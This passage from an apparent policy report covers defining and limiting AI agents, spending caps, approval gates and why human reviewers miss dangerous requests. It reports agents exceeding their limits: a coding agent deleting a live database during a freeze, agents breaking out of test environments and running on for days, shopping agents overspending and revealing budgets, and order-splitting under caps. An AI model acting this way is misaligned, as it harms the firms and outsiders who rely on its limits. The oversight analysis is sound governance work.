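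It works less well for an agent that moves between fields, as the purchasing agent does when it turns from chairs to translators, and a provider can avoid it by describing its product narrowly. California's inventory of the automated systems that state agencies use has a similar gap. It covers decisions in areas such as housing, credit and health care, and SB 1106 would have added agents whatever their field.

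### How much it may do unsupervised

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement, and they name each of five levels after the user's role. Applied to the chair order, the levels look like this:

- Level 1, operator: the employee runs the purchase and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of a quote.
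- Level 2, collaborator: the employee and the agent plan together and divide the work, and the employee can take over any part of it.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks for the employee's preferences. The employee can request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
- Level 4, approver: the agent contacts the employee only when it is stuck, needs a credential or reaches an action that requires sign-off.
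- Level 5, observer: the employee can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a program that can only do sums has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. This is useful to a regulator because a firm can comply by changing how the agent works with its user, without buying a weaker model. However, the firm can also reverse that change after an inspection.

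A rule that starts at Level 4 would cover the purchasing agent, which no capability threshold or list of fields does reliably. It would not cover an agent that deletes customer records whenever an employee tells it to, because that agent is at Level 1. The obvious way to avoid a rule that starts at Level 5 is to appoint someone to click "approve". Feng and colleagues note that a Level 4 agent may be about as risky as a Level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to proceed. Reed and colleagues see the same danger in AI that only gives advice, because the human who acts on the advice remains responsible but may at some point stop exercising judgment.

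Another loophole in the definitions is that Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI agent. This makes sense for describing systems of many agents, but a legislator who copied the scale unchanged would count the AI "CEO" in Project Vend as an approver, so a rule should say that the approver must be a person.

An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to define. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester gives it more help each round until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But this measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much supervision it gets. A bad purchasing agent that nobody supervises would fail alone and pass with help, so it would get a lower autonomy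 rating than a good one doing the same job.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) instead scores the orchestration code, the software that runs the agent. This avoids the cost and risk of a live test. Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how the user and the agent interact. The code and settings seem to be more direct evidence for a rule about what an agent may do, and observation can then check whether the person is actually involved.

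### Scoring several properties at once

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think autonomy is only part of what a regulator needs to know. They rate agents from 0 to 5 on four properties.

An agent's autonomy score indicates how much supervision it needs, from periodic review at the low end to continuous monitoring with an override near the top. Efficacy, a rough measure of risk, combines how much the agent can change with how consequential its surroundings are. Goal complexity runs from one direct aim to many competing subgoals, and a regulator can use it to judge how hard the agent will be to test. A tester can compare an agent's summary of a document with a human's, but has no such benchmark for a year of managing supplier relations. Regulators can approximate goal complexity by the longest task the agent can reliably finish, measured by the effort a person would need. Generality is the range of fields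 an agent can work in, which helps regulators judge whether a rule for a single sector would be enough.

In their examples, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy, so a rule based on autonomy alone would treat them alike. But AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy, because it can affect nothing except a game, while Claude scores 3.

The efficacy score is a poor fit for some software agents. It sorts an agent's surroundings into simulated, physical and "mediated", where the agent affects the world only through people. A purchasing agent that sends an order straight to a supplier's computer fits none of these properly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the score as a starting point that needs refinement, and a drafter would have to add a category for live digital systems. A firm could also dispute each of the scheme's four scores, so the scheme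 is probably better for deciding how strict a firm's duties should be than whether it has any.

### The single action

A rule can also regulate what a system does, regardless of its type. According to the law firm Taft, California's bot law, SB 1001, makes it unlawful to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity when selling to them or trying to influence their vote. The law applies to simple scripts as well as advanced models. But it requires an intent to mislead, which may be hard to prove when an agent chose the words and nobody at the company using the agent asked it to deceive anyone.

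To use this trigger more widely, a drafter needs a way to sort actions. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) set out five levels of "agency", their term for what a system can perceive and affect. At Level 1, the system only reasons about text it has been given. At Level 2, it uses safe local tools, such as code in a sealed environment, and at Level 3, it can read outside sources. At Level 4, it can make outside changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and at Level 5, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment. Safin and Balta stress that reversibility depends on the action and what undoing it would involve, so a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

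A rule that applies only to specified actions misses any the drafter failed to foresee. Firms can also avoid it by splitting a $500,000 contract into sixty orders of under $9,000. Or an agent can save a "draft" order that an ordinary program submits an hour later. The rule should therefore treat linked actions as one and apply based on their final effect.

### Three test cases

Suppose a firm has a coding agent, built on a very large model, that repairs its website overnight unsupervised. At first the agent works on an isolated copy of the site. Later the firm gives it the password to the live site and the customer database. The table shows whether each trigger would cover the coding agent before and after that change, and whether it would cover the purchasing agent.

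| Trigger | Coding agent, test copy | Coding agent, live access | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large model | Yes | Yes | Only if its model is large enough |
| High-risk field | No | Only if the live system is in a listed field | Not when it buys chairs |
| Autonomy at Level 4 or 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change outside a test environment that is costly to undo | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the action trigger reliably distinguishes a test copy from the live system, and most of the risk depends on that difference. In 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. According to a press account that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Running the same command on a disposable copy would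 have done very little harm.

Exempting test environments from a rule is safe only if they are actually isolated. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Google model reached three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents.

### When a deployer adds a tool

The coding agent's provider might have labelled it "for test environments only" at release. Once the firm gives the agent the database password, that label still describes what the provider sold but no longer describes the agent in use. The added access moves the agent from Level 2 to Level 5 on Safin and Balta's scale, without any change to the model.

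Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, as operating at autonomy Levels 1 to 3 while someone designs an agent and at Level 5 once events trigger the agent automatically. Agents need approval for their actions by default, but those that run in the background can act without it. Knowledge of the agent is split between the platform and the business, so neither is well placed to give it a permanent label for its autonomy level.

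The classification should therefore apply to the agent as currently set up, and the deployer should have to revisit it after adding a tool, removing an approval gate or moving the agent to a new environment. The autonomy certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues would similarly lapse when an agent's tools or environment change.

A full review of every new tool would be too burdensome for a firm that connects new ones every week. Safin and Balta's sensible filter is that a new tool increases agency only if it expands what the agent can accomplish. A database password meets that test, but a second search engine usually doesn't.

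### Sparing small users and small stakes

A bakery that uses an agent to reorder flour should not have to keep the same paperwork as a bank. The simplest way to lighten its paperwork is to set a threshold, but the effect depends heavily on what the drafter chooses to count.

A threshold for each action is easy to apply but would miss the duplicate chair orders. If the rule covered only orders above $10,000, it would exclude all thirty $9,000 orders, which total $270,000. If the threshold were instead $50,000 for all orders in a day, the rule would cover the firm from the sixth order.

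A rule could also use popularity or company size to define which agents it covers. Staufer and colleagues considered an agent eligible for their index only if it showed at least one sign of significance, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub or a developer worth $1 billion. These figures help to find influential products, but as legal thresholds they would miss a small company's powerful private agent. The index also leaves out internal products, so it would not have included the OpenAI research model behind the July incident.

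The main objection to any such exemption is that agents that are harmless individually can do a lot of damage together. A purchasing product might have 5,000 small customers, each spending $20,000 a month through it. If an update makes every agent overpay by 2%, the customers lose $2 million a month in total, but each loses only $400, which few would notice. Staufer and colleagues warn that agents' shared dependence on a few model families could create single points of failure. Agents can also harm people through their dealings with each other, for example through the coordination failures and collusion that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention.

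This is a good reason to exempt the bakery, but not the company that sold it the agent. The seller's total should include all its customers. But a seller may not know what its customers' agents are doing, and requiring it to find out would mean more monitoring of small businesses.

### A model definition

The following wording puts these choices together:

> "Covered agent" means an AI system that, alone or with other software, chooses its own steps toward a goal and can, as currently configured, change anything outside an isolated test environment. Changes include making a payment, placing an order, messaging a third party, and altering or deleting a record. A deployer is exempt while its agents together commit it to less than [amount] in any 30 days and cannot permanently delete records. This exemption does not apply to providers.

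The wording covers the purchasing agent and the coding agent with live access, but not the one confined to a test copy. It doesn't mention human approval, because excluding supervised agents would give firms a reason to appoint someone to approve actions without checking them. The definition is broad enough to cover an assistant that answers one person's email, which is tolerable only if the duties depend on the action and are light for most actions.

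The phrase "chooses its own steps" will cause arguments, because a seller may say that its product follows a fixed workflow and uses a model only to fill in the blanks. Staufer and colleagues used a more concrete test, which requires that an agent can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. An inspector could easily check this, but a developer could avoid the test with as little effort by building an agent that stops after two calls and starts again.

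The term "isolated" is also difficult to apply, since OpenAI believed its own test environment was cut off. A firm that relies on the exemption should have to show that its isolation works, though even a careful firm may not discover a failure until an agent gets out.

The definition excludes agents that only read, though some of them are dangerous. For example, an agent that searches the web can leak a company's confidential text in its queries. The definition also excludes an agent that only recommends suppliers, even if the employee who places the orders has accepted every recommendation for a year.

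Any cutoff amount for the exemption will be somewhat arbitrary. A firm could also stay below it by dividing its purchases among subsidiaries, so the law would have to count companies under common control as one deployer.

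## Setting limits on what an agent may do without approval

Once a definition covers the purchasing agent, the drafter still has to decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may never take. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that popular toolkits for connecting agents, such as AutoGen and LangGraph, do not specify how much autonomy each agent should get or when someone should intervene.

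### The kinds of limit

An autonomy limit can forbid an action, require approval for it, or allow it up to a cap. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) illustrates the first two with a hypothetical hospital agent that prepares patients for discharge. The agent may read charts and compare medication lists without asking, and it may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. It may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to a patient or change a standing medication order, even if someone tells it to.

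If a hospital prohibits an agent from discharging patients, a clinician still can by signing the order. A prohibition takes more effort than an approval gate because the person has to carry out the act, rather than just click to approve what the agent has prepared. That effort also makes it harder to approve something without thinking.

An approval requirement must specify when the agent has to stop. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where the agent always stops at a set step, from escalation, where the agent decides to stop, perhaps because its inputs contradict each other. Escalation helps with problems that nobody could list in advance, but it is a poor basis for a legal limit because an agent that has misjudged a situation may also misjudge whether to ask. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent stopped to question its authority, then continued, relying on what another agent told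 it. A rule should therefore fix the checkpoints and treat escalation as an additional safeguard.

Caps let the agent act without approval up to a set limit. A cap on value limits the money at stake, and a cap on rate limits how many actions the agent takes in an hour or a day. A cap on duration sets when the agent's authority ends, so permission to furnish a new office expires when the office opens. A cap on spread limits how many people, records or systems the agent can affect, which is useful for actions that have no price. For example, an agent that may email only five suppliers a day can't send a mistaken cancellation to all 800 at once.

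*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, describes limiting everything an agent might do as difficult and limiting which resources it can reach as more tractable. Its scheme includes permissions that expire and permissions that apply only under a stated condition, such as within a given region. This approach suggests attaching caps to something countable, such as an account or a mailbox.

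Arora and colleagues would also require developers to state when an agent must give up, for example after a maximum number of attempts or at a deadline. They note that letting an agent keep trying is a design decision, and that runaway behaviour often starts when developers don't make that decision explicitly. OpenAI's agents, for example, carried on for days after they had their answer.

Any of these limits is much weaker if it exists only as an instruction to the model. *Agentic commerce*, an article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin on contracts made by AI, describes research in which agents shopping online for a mobile phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget 10% of the time. The figure rose toward 20% when the user set a mid-range budget. Apparently, only the agent's instructions limited what it could spend. A payment system that declined anything over the maximum would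 have prevented those purchases.

A firm can also loosen a limit as the agent builds up a record of safe use. It might cap the purchasing agent's orders at $500 each, then raise the cap to $10,000 after three months without a serious error, much as it would for a new employee. There seems to be little evidence on how to do this well. *Minimal Oversight* mentions a framework by Tomašev and colleagues (2026) that covers reputation systems for agents, but notes that the framework offers no formal bounds.

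If an agent completes *n* similar, independent orders without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 such orders, the agent might still get one in a hundred badly wrong. That may be tolerable at $500 an order. But this record is almost no evidence of how the agent would handle a $500,000 contract, because it has never handled one.

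The agent's track record should also lapse when the provider replaces the model, because it reflects the old model's performance. Patient fraud is harder to guard against. For example, a supplier could send honest quotes for three months, wait for the limit to rise, and then send a fraudulent one.

### Why a cap on each order is not enough

Suppose a firm caps its office-supplies agent at €200 per order. If the agent can place 60 orders an hour for eight hours a day, it can place 480 orders and spend €96,000 a day without exceeding that limit. A daily cap of €1,000 would limit total spending regardless of the number of orders.

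The most an agent can spend is the cap per order times the number of orders it can place in an hour times the hours before someone stops it. Capping one of these factors does little if the others can grow. A daily spending cap limits the total directly, however the agent divides its purchases.

An agent may split an order to stay under a cap without any bad intent. If it has to buy €1,200 of toner and the system rejects any order above €200, it may treat six smaller orders as the obvious solution. It is better to apply the cap to the combined total than to ban "deliberate" splitting, because such a ban would miss this case and an agent's intent is difficult to prove.

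If a daily spending cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend €1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another €1,000 two minutes later. A rolling cap, which counts spending over the previous 24 hours, prevents this. Even then, €1,000 a day comes to €365,000 a year, so a firm worried about slow losses needs a monthly or annual cap too. A purchase should count toward the cap when the agent commits the firm to pay, because the supplier might not collect the money for another 30 days. Any purchases by sub-agents have to count toward the same cap.

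The €200 cap is still worth keeping because it blocks any single purchase above that amount. Together, the two caps would have stopped the run of 480 orders after the fifth.

The two caps would also block the order for forty desk chairs. Raising them enough to allow the chairs would allow a lot of other spending. The firm can instead send any order over a cap to an approval gate, where a person reviews it, and let routine toner orders go through without review.

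### Sorting actions

The right limit for an action depends partly on how easily the firm can reverse it, how much harm it could do, whether the harm would fall on outsiders, and how long the action can wait for review.

A sensible first test is whether an action can be reversed, because the risk of a mistake that the firm can undo cheaply rarely justifies making people wait for approval. The deadline for reversing it also matters, since a supplier may accept a cancellation only within 24 hours.

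The size of the harm should be the worst plausible result, including repeats like the thirty chair orders.

Harm to outsiders deserves extra weight because they did not choose to use the agent. Someone writing the rules might set stricter limits on actions such as deleting customers' records, even when the likely loss is modest.

The time available for review is easy to forget. If a reviewer takes two hours to respond and the action can't wait ten minutes, requiring approval in effect prohibits the action.

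A workable default is to let the agent act alone, within set limits, when the action is easy to undo, minor even if repeated, and affects only the firm. Actions that are hard to undo or could seriously hurt someone outside the firm should require approval. The drafter should forbid actions whose worst result would be intolerable even with a competent reviewer in place. When there is no time for review, the agent should be allowed to take only the mildest step that keeps the situation from getting worse, and should report it at once.

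For the purchasing agent, the results might look like this:

| Action | Cost of undoing it | Worst plausible harm | Effect on outsiders | Can it wait? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask suppliers for quotes | Low | Wasted time | Slight | Yes | Cap on emails per day |
| Order $9,000 of chairs | Low for a day, then high | $270,000 if repeated thirty times | Slight | For days | Rolling spending cap, with a gate above it |
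| Sign a $500,000 software contract | High | Most of the price | Slight | For weeks | Gate |
| Drop a small supplier permanently | Low for the firm | Worse prices | Possibly serious | For weeks | Gate |
| Delete purchase records | Very high without a backup | No evidence in a dispute | Possibly serious | Yes | Forbidden |
| Hold a payment after a supplier's bank details suddenly change | Low | A late payment | Moderate | No | Allowed, with an immediate report |

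People could reasonably disagree about some of these. A firm with 5,000 suppliers might find it excessive to require approval each time an agent drops one, but a carpenter who supplies it would probably want that requirement.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives a more formal way to sort actions. It notes that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every action taken under them. It defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that meet four conditions. Roughly, an action must fit what the user meant, rest on adequate evidence, follow the required procedure, and fall within what the institution permits. The agent acts inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or do nothing outside it.

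Often the agent can't be sure that the conditions hold, since an email asking for chairs may be ambiguous. The paper therefore also gives a version with probabilities, in which the agent may take an action *a* only if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(*a*))

Here R(*a*) is a score for the severity of the action, and α is the required probability, which never falls as severity rises. A firm might require 90% for a box of paper and 99.9% for the software contract.

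Unlike a simple list of actions, this threshold accounts for the fact that the same doubt should stop a large purchase but not a small one. But in practice the probability may come from the model's own judgment. An agent that received thirty copies of one email might have been quite sure that each was a genuine request. The threshold can supplement a spending cap but shouldn't replace it, because the cap works however confident the agent is.

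### Acts that no agent may conclude

Firms can set most of these limits themselves, but a limit on which contracts an agent can validly make needs legislation, because it also affects the other party. For this purpose, Hacker and Holweg propose a statutory list of legal acts that cannot be delegated.

Suppose the list included every contract worth more than €1 million. The agent could still find a supplier, negotiate and draft the terms, but a person with authority would have to sign the contract. An hour of a director's time costs little compared with a contract of that size. It is also reasonable to expect the seller to check that a person signed, which would be unreasonable for a €50 order of printer paper.

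The value of a contract can be hard to measure. As with spending caps, the law would have to add linked contracts together, because a lease that keeps renewing at €40,000 a month passes €1 million in its 26th month. A guarantee of another company's debts may have no price and still ruin the firm that gives it. The list would therefore need to name kinds of act, such as guarantees and the settlement of lawsuits, as well as an amount.

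Futurium's *The Interposition Problem*, a contribution to a European Commission forum that does not represent the Commission's view, also proposes sorting actions into delegable and non-delegable. It focuses on the degree of "genuine human authorship" behind an agent's act, which suggests a different reason for making an action non-delegable. Resigning from a job or consenting to surgery matters because a particular person decided to do it, and an agent can't make that person's decision for them even if it always guesses correctly what they would choose.

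Legislators would also have to decide what happens if an agent concludes a listed contract anyway. If the contract is void, a supplier that has already delivered €1.2 million of equipment has to try to get it back. Worse, a firm that regretted a deal could get out of it by pointing out that its own agent had signed. If the contract stands and the firm pays a fine, the supplier is safe, but the list protects nobody unless regulators enforce it.

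A compromise is to make the contract binding only once a person at the firm confirms it. The deadline for confirming would need to be short, or the firm could wait to see whether prices fell. The supplier should be free to withdraw until the firm confirms. For orders below the threshold, the ordinary rule that a firm is bound by its automated orders could stay.

### Authority grades that other machines can read

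Hacker and Holweg's "traffic light" system, which grades tasks by operational risk, would be more useful if suppliers' software could read the grades. A supplier that receives an order from a firm's purchasing agent generally can't tell whether the firm allowed it. If orders carried a digitally signed statement of the agent's authority, the supplier's software could refuse those graded red and hold those graded amber until proof of approval arrived. A company that the agent doesn't control would then do the checking, which would help if the agent tried to get around its own firm's limits.

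*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define the agent's authority. Software called a "legal interlock" would check each proposed action against those documents and block any that the documents do not permit. When two organisations deal with each other, the system would also compare the results from both sides' interlocks.

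Such a system has to stay current, because suppliers can't rely on a grade signed in January if the firm suspended the agent in March. It could also reveal the agent's spending limit, and a supplier that sees a limit of €10,000 has good reason to quote €9,950. Gilbert + Tobin report that agents in the phone-buying study routinely disclosed their private budget limits despite instructions not to. The signed statement should therefore confirm only that the firm authorises this order at this price. The firm should also restrict how often a supplier can request confirmation, or the supplier could find the limit by trying one price after another.

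Grades would not have stopped the thirty chair orders. Each was an ordinary furniture purchase and would have shown green.

### A limit on one kind of decision: California's SB 903

Legislators can also reserve only one kind of decision for people. California's SB 903 would have done this for psychotherapy. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 and the Senate agreed to the final text 40 to 0. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds majority needed in each house to override a veto, but overrides are rare.

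The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, named five things that nobody could let AI do in psychotherapy or screening without "review and approval by a licensed professional":

- make therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with patients
- generate recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans
- detect emotions or mental states
- carry out triage or screening, meaning the assessment of how urgently someone needs care and of what kind

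An AI system could have talked with patients without this approval if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law.

Legislators softened the limit as the bill progressed. The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show that an earlier version barred licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions. The final version requires approval for such decisions instead of banning them, but it applies to any individual or company.

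It would also have let an AI system give someone a standard questionnaire, score it by fixed rules and send the score to a professional, but not use the score to judge the person's condition. The system would have needed no approval to advise someone who expressed serious mental health concerns to talk to a professional. That exception makes sense, since delaying such advice until a reviewer was free could do real harm.

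A therapists' association that supported the approval requirement, quoted by Senator Padilla's office, argued that clients put their trust in a person and that technology can miss emotional cues or make psychotic episodes worse. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), the trade group TechNet objected in August, before the final amendments, that the bill put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools when behavioural health workers were already scarce.

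The Nonalgorithmic article defends requiring a clinician's approval with an example from Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA official. Using a counselling agent may go well in moderation and badly at more than 12 hours a day, and the article says that only a clinician can tell the difference. This seems backwards, because software can count the hours, which a clinician who sees the patient once a fortnight can't do. Sharfstein makes a better argument for approval when he observes that an agent can affect more people in a day than any clinician. A single flaw in how an agent judges urgency could misdirect thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

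The bill did not say whether the professional had to approve each diagnosis or could review the tool once and approve everything it later produced, and other drafters should avoid this gap. A busy clinic would prefer a single review, but then the approval requirement would achieve very little. Approving each message in a live conversation, however, is hardly practical. The bill was more precise about who could approve, listing 18 kinds of professional, though these included interns and supervised trainees.

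On the day of the veto, Newsom signed a similar limit for employment. SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The word "solely" may weaken the law, since a manager who skims the system's recommendation and signs it could claim to have made the decision. The business group CalChamber worried instead that overly broad definitions would make the law hard to comply with.

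Limits like these are easy to explain, and they apply no matter how capable the AI is. But they leave almost everything else unregulated, including the purchasing agent.

### Whether to ban fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. Safin and Balta summarise their reasoning as follows. Risks to people increase steadily with autonomy, and semi-autonomous systems, which preserve meaningful human oversight, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

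The Hugging Face incident lends this some support. The break-in happened during testing, before OpenAI had released anything, so a rule on how customers use agents would have come too late. A ban would also remove the temptation to raise a limit a little every few months because nothing has gone wrong yet. Autonomy can also do harm without an accident. Safin and Balta cite research in which people saw decisions fully delegated to AI as less fair than decisions a person helped make, and trusted the responsible official less as a result.

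Autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger, because danger also depends on what an agent can change. Safin and Balta describe an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It runs with almost no human involvement, but it can only read outside sources and cannot alter official records, and they consider it viable even under strict compliance rules. They see far higher barriers to another highly autonomous agent, which carries out a whole procurement process and writes to official records at every step while a person only watches.

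The same agent can also be safe in one setting and risky in another. Sharfstein's example is an agent that adjusts blood pressure medication. A patient may trust it when a physician recommends it, but the same software may carry more risk if anyone can use it outside an established relationship with a physician. Unlike a ban, a limit that depends on context can allow the first use and restrict the second.

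Human approval also takes a lot of staff time. If a firm runs 400 agents, and each makes 20 requests a day that take three minutes each to review, the reviews take 400 hours a day, which is full-time work for 50 people. With that workload, many firms would either give up on agents or approve requests without reading them.

Waiting for approval is sometimes riskier than letting an agent act alone. Suppose a security agent notices at 3 a.m. that someone is using a stolen password to copy customer records, and the person who can approve a response starts work at eight. If the agent has to wait, the intruder has five hours to keep copying. If the agent suspends the account immediately and turns out to be wrong, an employee can't log in until morning. Here more autonomy reduces risk, so risk doesn't always rise with autonomy. But this exception is narrow and wouldn't justify letting the agent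 wipe the server.

How much the two sides disagree depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Banning every agent that works overnight without supervision would remove the legislation scanner and the security agent, with little benefit. A narrower ban, covering only agents that no person can limit or stop, seems right. It would do almost no harm, because it is hard to think of a firm that needs such an agent. An inspector could check compliance by asking whether the agent can change its own limits or approve its own requests, directly or through another agent.

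### What evidence would move the line

Whether an action belongs behind a gate is partly a matter of arithmetic. A gate is worth having when

*p* × *c* × *H* > cost of the review + cost of the delay

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *H* is the harm avoided. Suppose 1% of $9,000 chair orders are mistaken, reviewers catch half of the mistakes, and each costs $3,000 to sort out. The gate then saves $15 per order, which is roughly what ten minutes of an employee's time costs. If a mistaken software contract would lose the firm $200,000, the same error rates give a saving of $1,000 per contract, and the gate is clearly worthwhile.

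Those figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Arora and colleagues note that 25 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index have no disclosed internal safety evaluations. A regulator could ask firms for error rates by type of action and by model version, along with the rates for human staff doing the same work. Data on how long requests wait, and what firms lose in the meantime, would show whether complaints about bottlenecks are justified. It would also help to know what agents do when they reach a cap, since an agent that asks for approval is a better candidate for a higher limit than one that starts splitting orders.

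The share of requests that reviewers refuse is harder to interpret. A rate near zero could mean that the agent is reliable and the approval step is unnecessary, or that reviewers are approving requests without reading them.

Firms should decide in advance what result would justify more autonomy, or they could use almost any result to justify it. Arora and colleagues suggest doing this when deciding whether to use an agent at all. Their hospital would adopt a discharge agent only if it cut delays or medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. A firm could do the same before raising a spending cap, and also state what result would lower the cap.

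This works only for errors that are common enough to count. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes about three million actions without a disastrous error to show that the chance of one is below one in a million, and no firm signs that many million-euro contracts. For the rarest and worst outcomes, the drafter has to base the limit on what the agent could destroy and whether anyone could restore it, however good the agent's record is.

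## Making human approval and monitoring effective

Requiring human approval protects people only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. Many organisations rely on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Data from 2026 suggests that reviewers often miss dangerous requests, although firms can do quite a lot to help them catch more.

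### How often people approve

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks the user before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Sixty-two percent of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The Decoder, reporting on another Anthropic study, says new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom.

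Low refusal rates like these don't by themselves show that anyone is careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its Codex coding agent approves 99.1% of the requests that reach it. A rule that treated a high approval rate as proof of rubber-stamping would therefore punish firms with good agents.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

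Anthropic was about to make the automated check its default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or customers at risk. The decline over a session may partly reflect who got that far, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

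### Why reviewers miss harmful requests

Fatigue partly explains why reviewers keep approving an agent's requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep work moving instead of growing trust. This is a problem for a firm that raises an agent's spending cap after three months of approvals, because those approvals may reflect the reviewers' habits or haste more than the agent's reliability.

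Approval requests also often leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that requests with no context leave users "essentially guessing", and that the most common kind in commercial products, a raw command on a single line, gives the least information.

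Even an attentive reviewer could approve one of the duplicate chair orders. If the firm divides thirty requests among twenty employees, most of them see one ordinary order for forty chairs and have no reason to refuse it unless they know that the agent has already placed the same order.

More time and information may not be enough if reviewers don't know what to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though the share of defects they found varied substantially. A firm therefore can't rely on reviewers' own judgment of how well they are doing.

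People also tend to defer to machines, a tendency known as automation bias. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, while others require officials to keep their discretion or be meaningfully involved. Green argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, partly because of automation bias. He argues that the policies can then make matters worse, because having a human overseer makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and gives the agency and its vendor a way to avoid blame.

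Green's conclusion is about advice to officials, which differs from an agent's requests to place an order. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that empirical work on oversight consists largely of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. But Anthropic's results with an actual coding agent support Green's conclusion. Telling reviewers to watch for automation bias, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act in effect does, probably achieves little unless their working conditions also change.

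### What full review would cost

Suppose a firm runs 500 agents and each makes 40 approval requests a day, or 20,000 in total. If each review takes 30 seconds, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight hours without a break. At two minutes each, it takes about 667 hours, or 83 people.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the firm's reviewers receive 20 harmful requests a day. If they catch 60%, they let eight through. At the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, they would let 17 through.

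Even 60% may be optimistic for this kind of job. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request handles 960 a day, of which about one is harmful. Anthropic's testers were catching very little by the fiftieth request, which this reviewer would reach after 25 minutes. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green has made a similar point about the people who oversee Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts, who are "on a tight schedule".

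The firm can't work out how many reviewers it needs from a vendor's accuracy score. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If those shares applied to 20,000 requests a day, the difference would be 1,920 reviews, or 64 hours at two minutes each. Before signing, a buyer should ask what share of the system's work people would need to review to meet the buyer's reliability target.

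### Fewer and better-chosen requests

Human involvement can still be worthwhile. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which agents working with a person did better than agents working alone. The firm should use people's attention where it helps.

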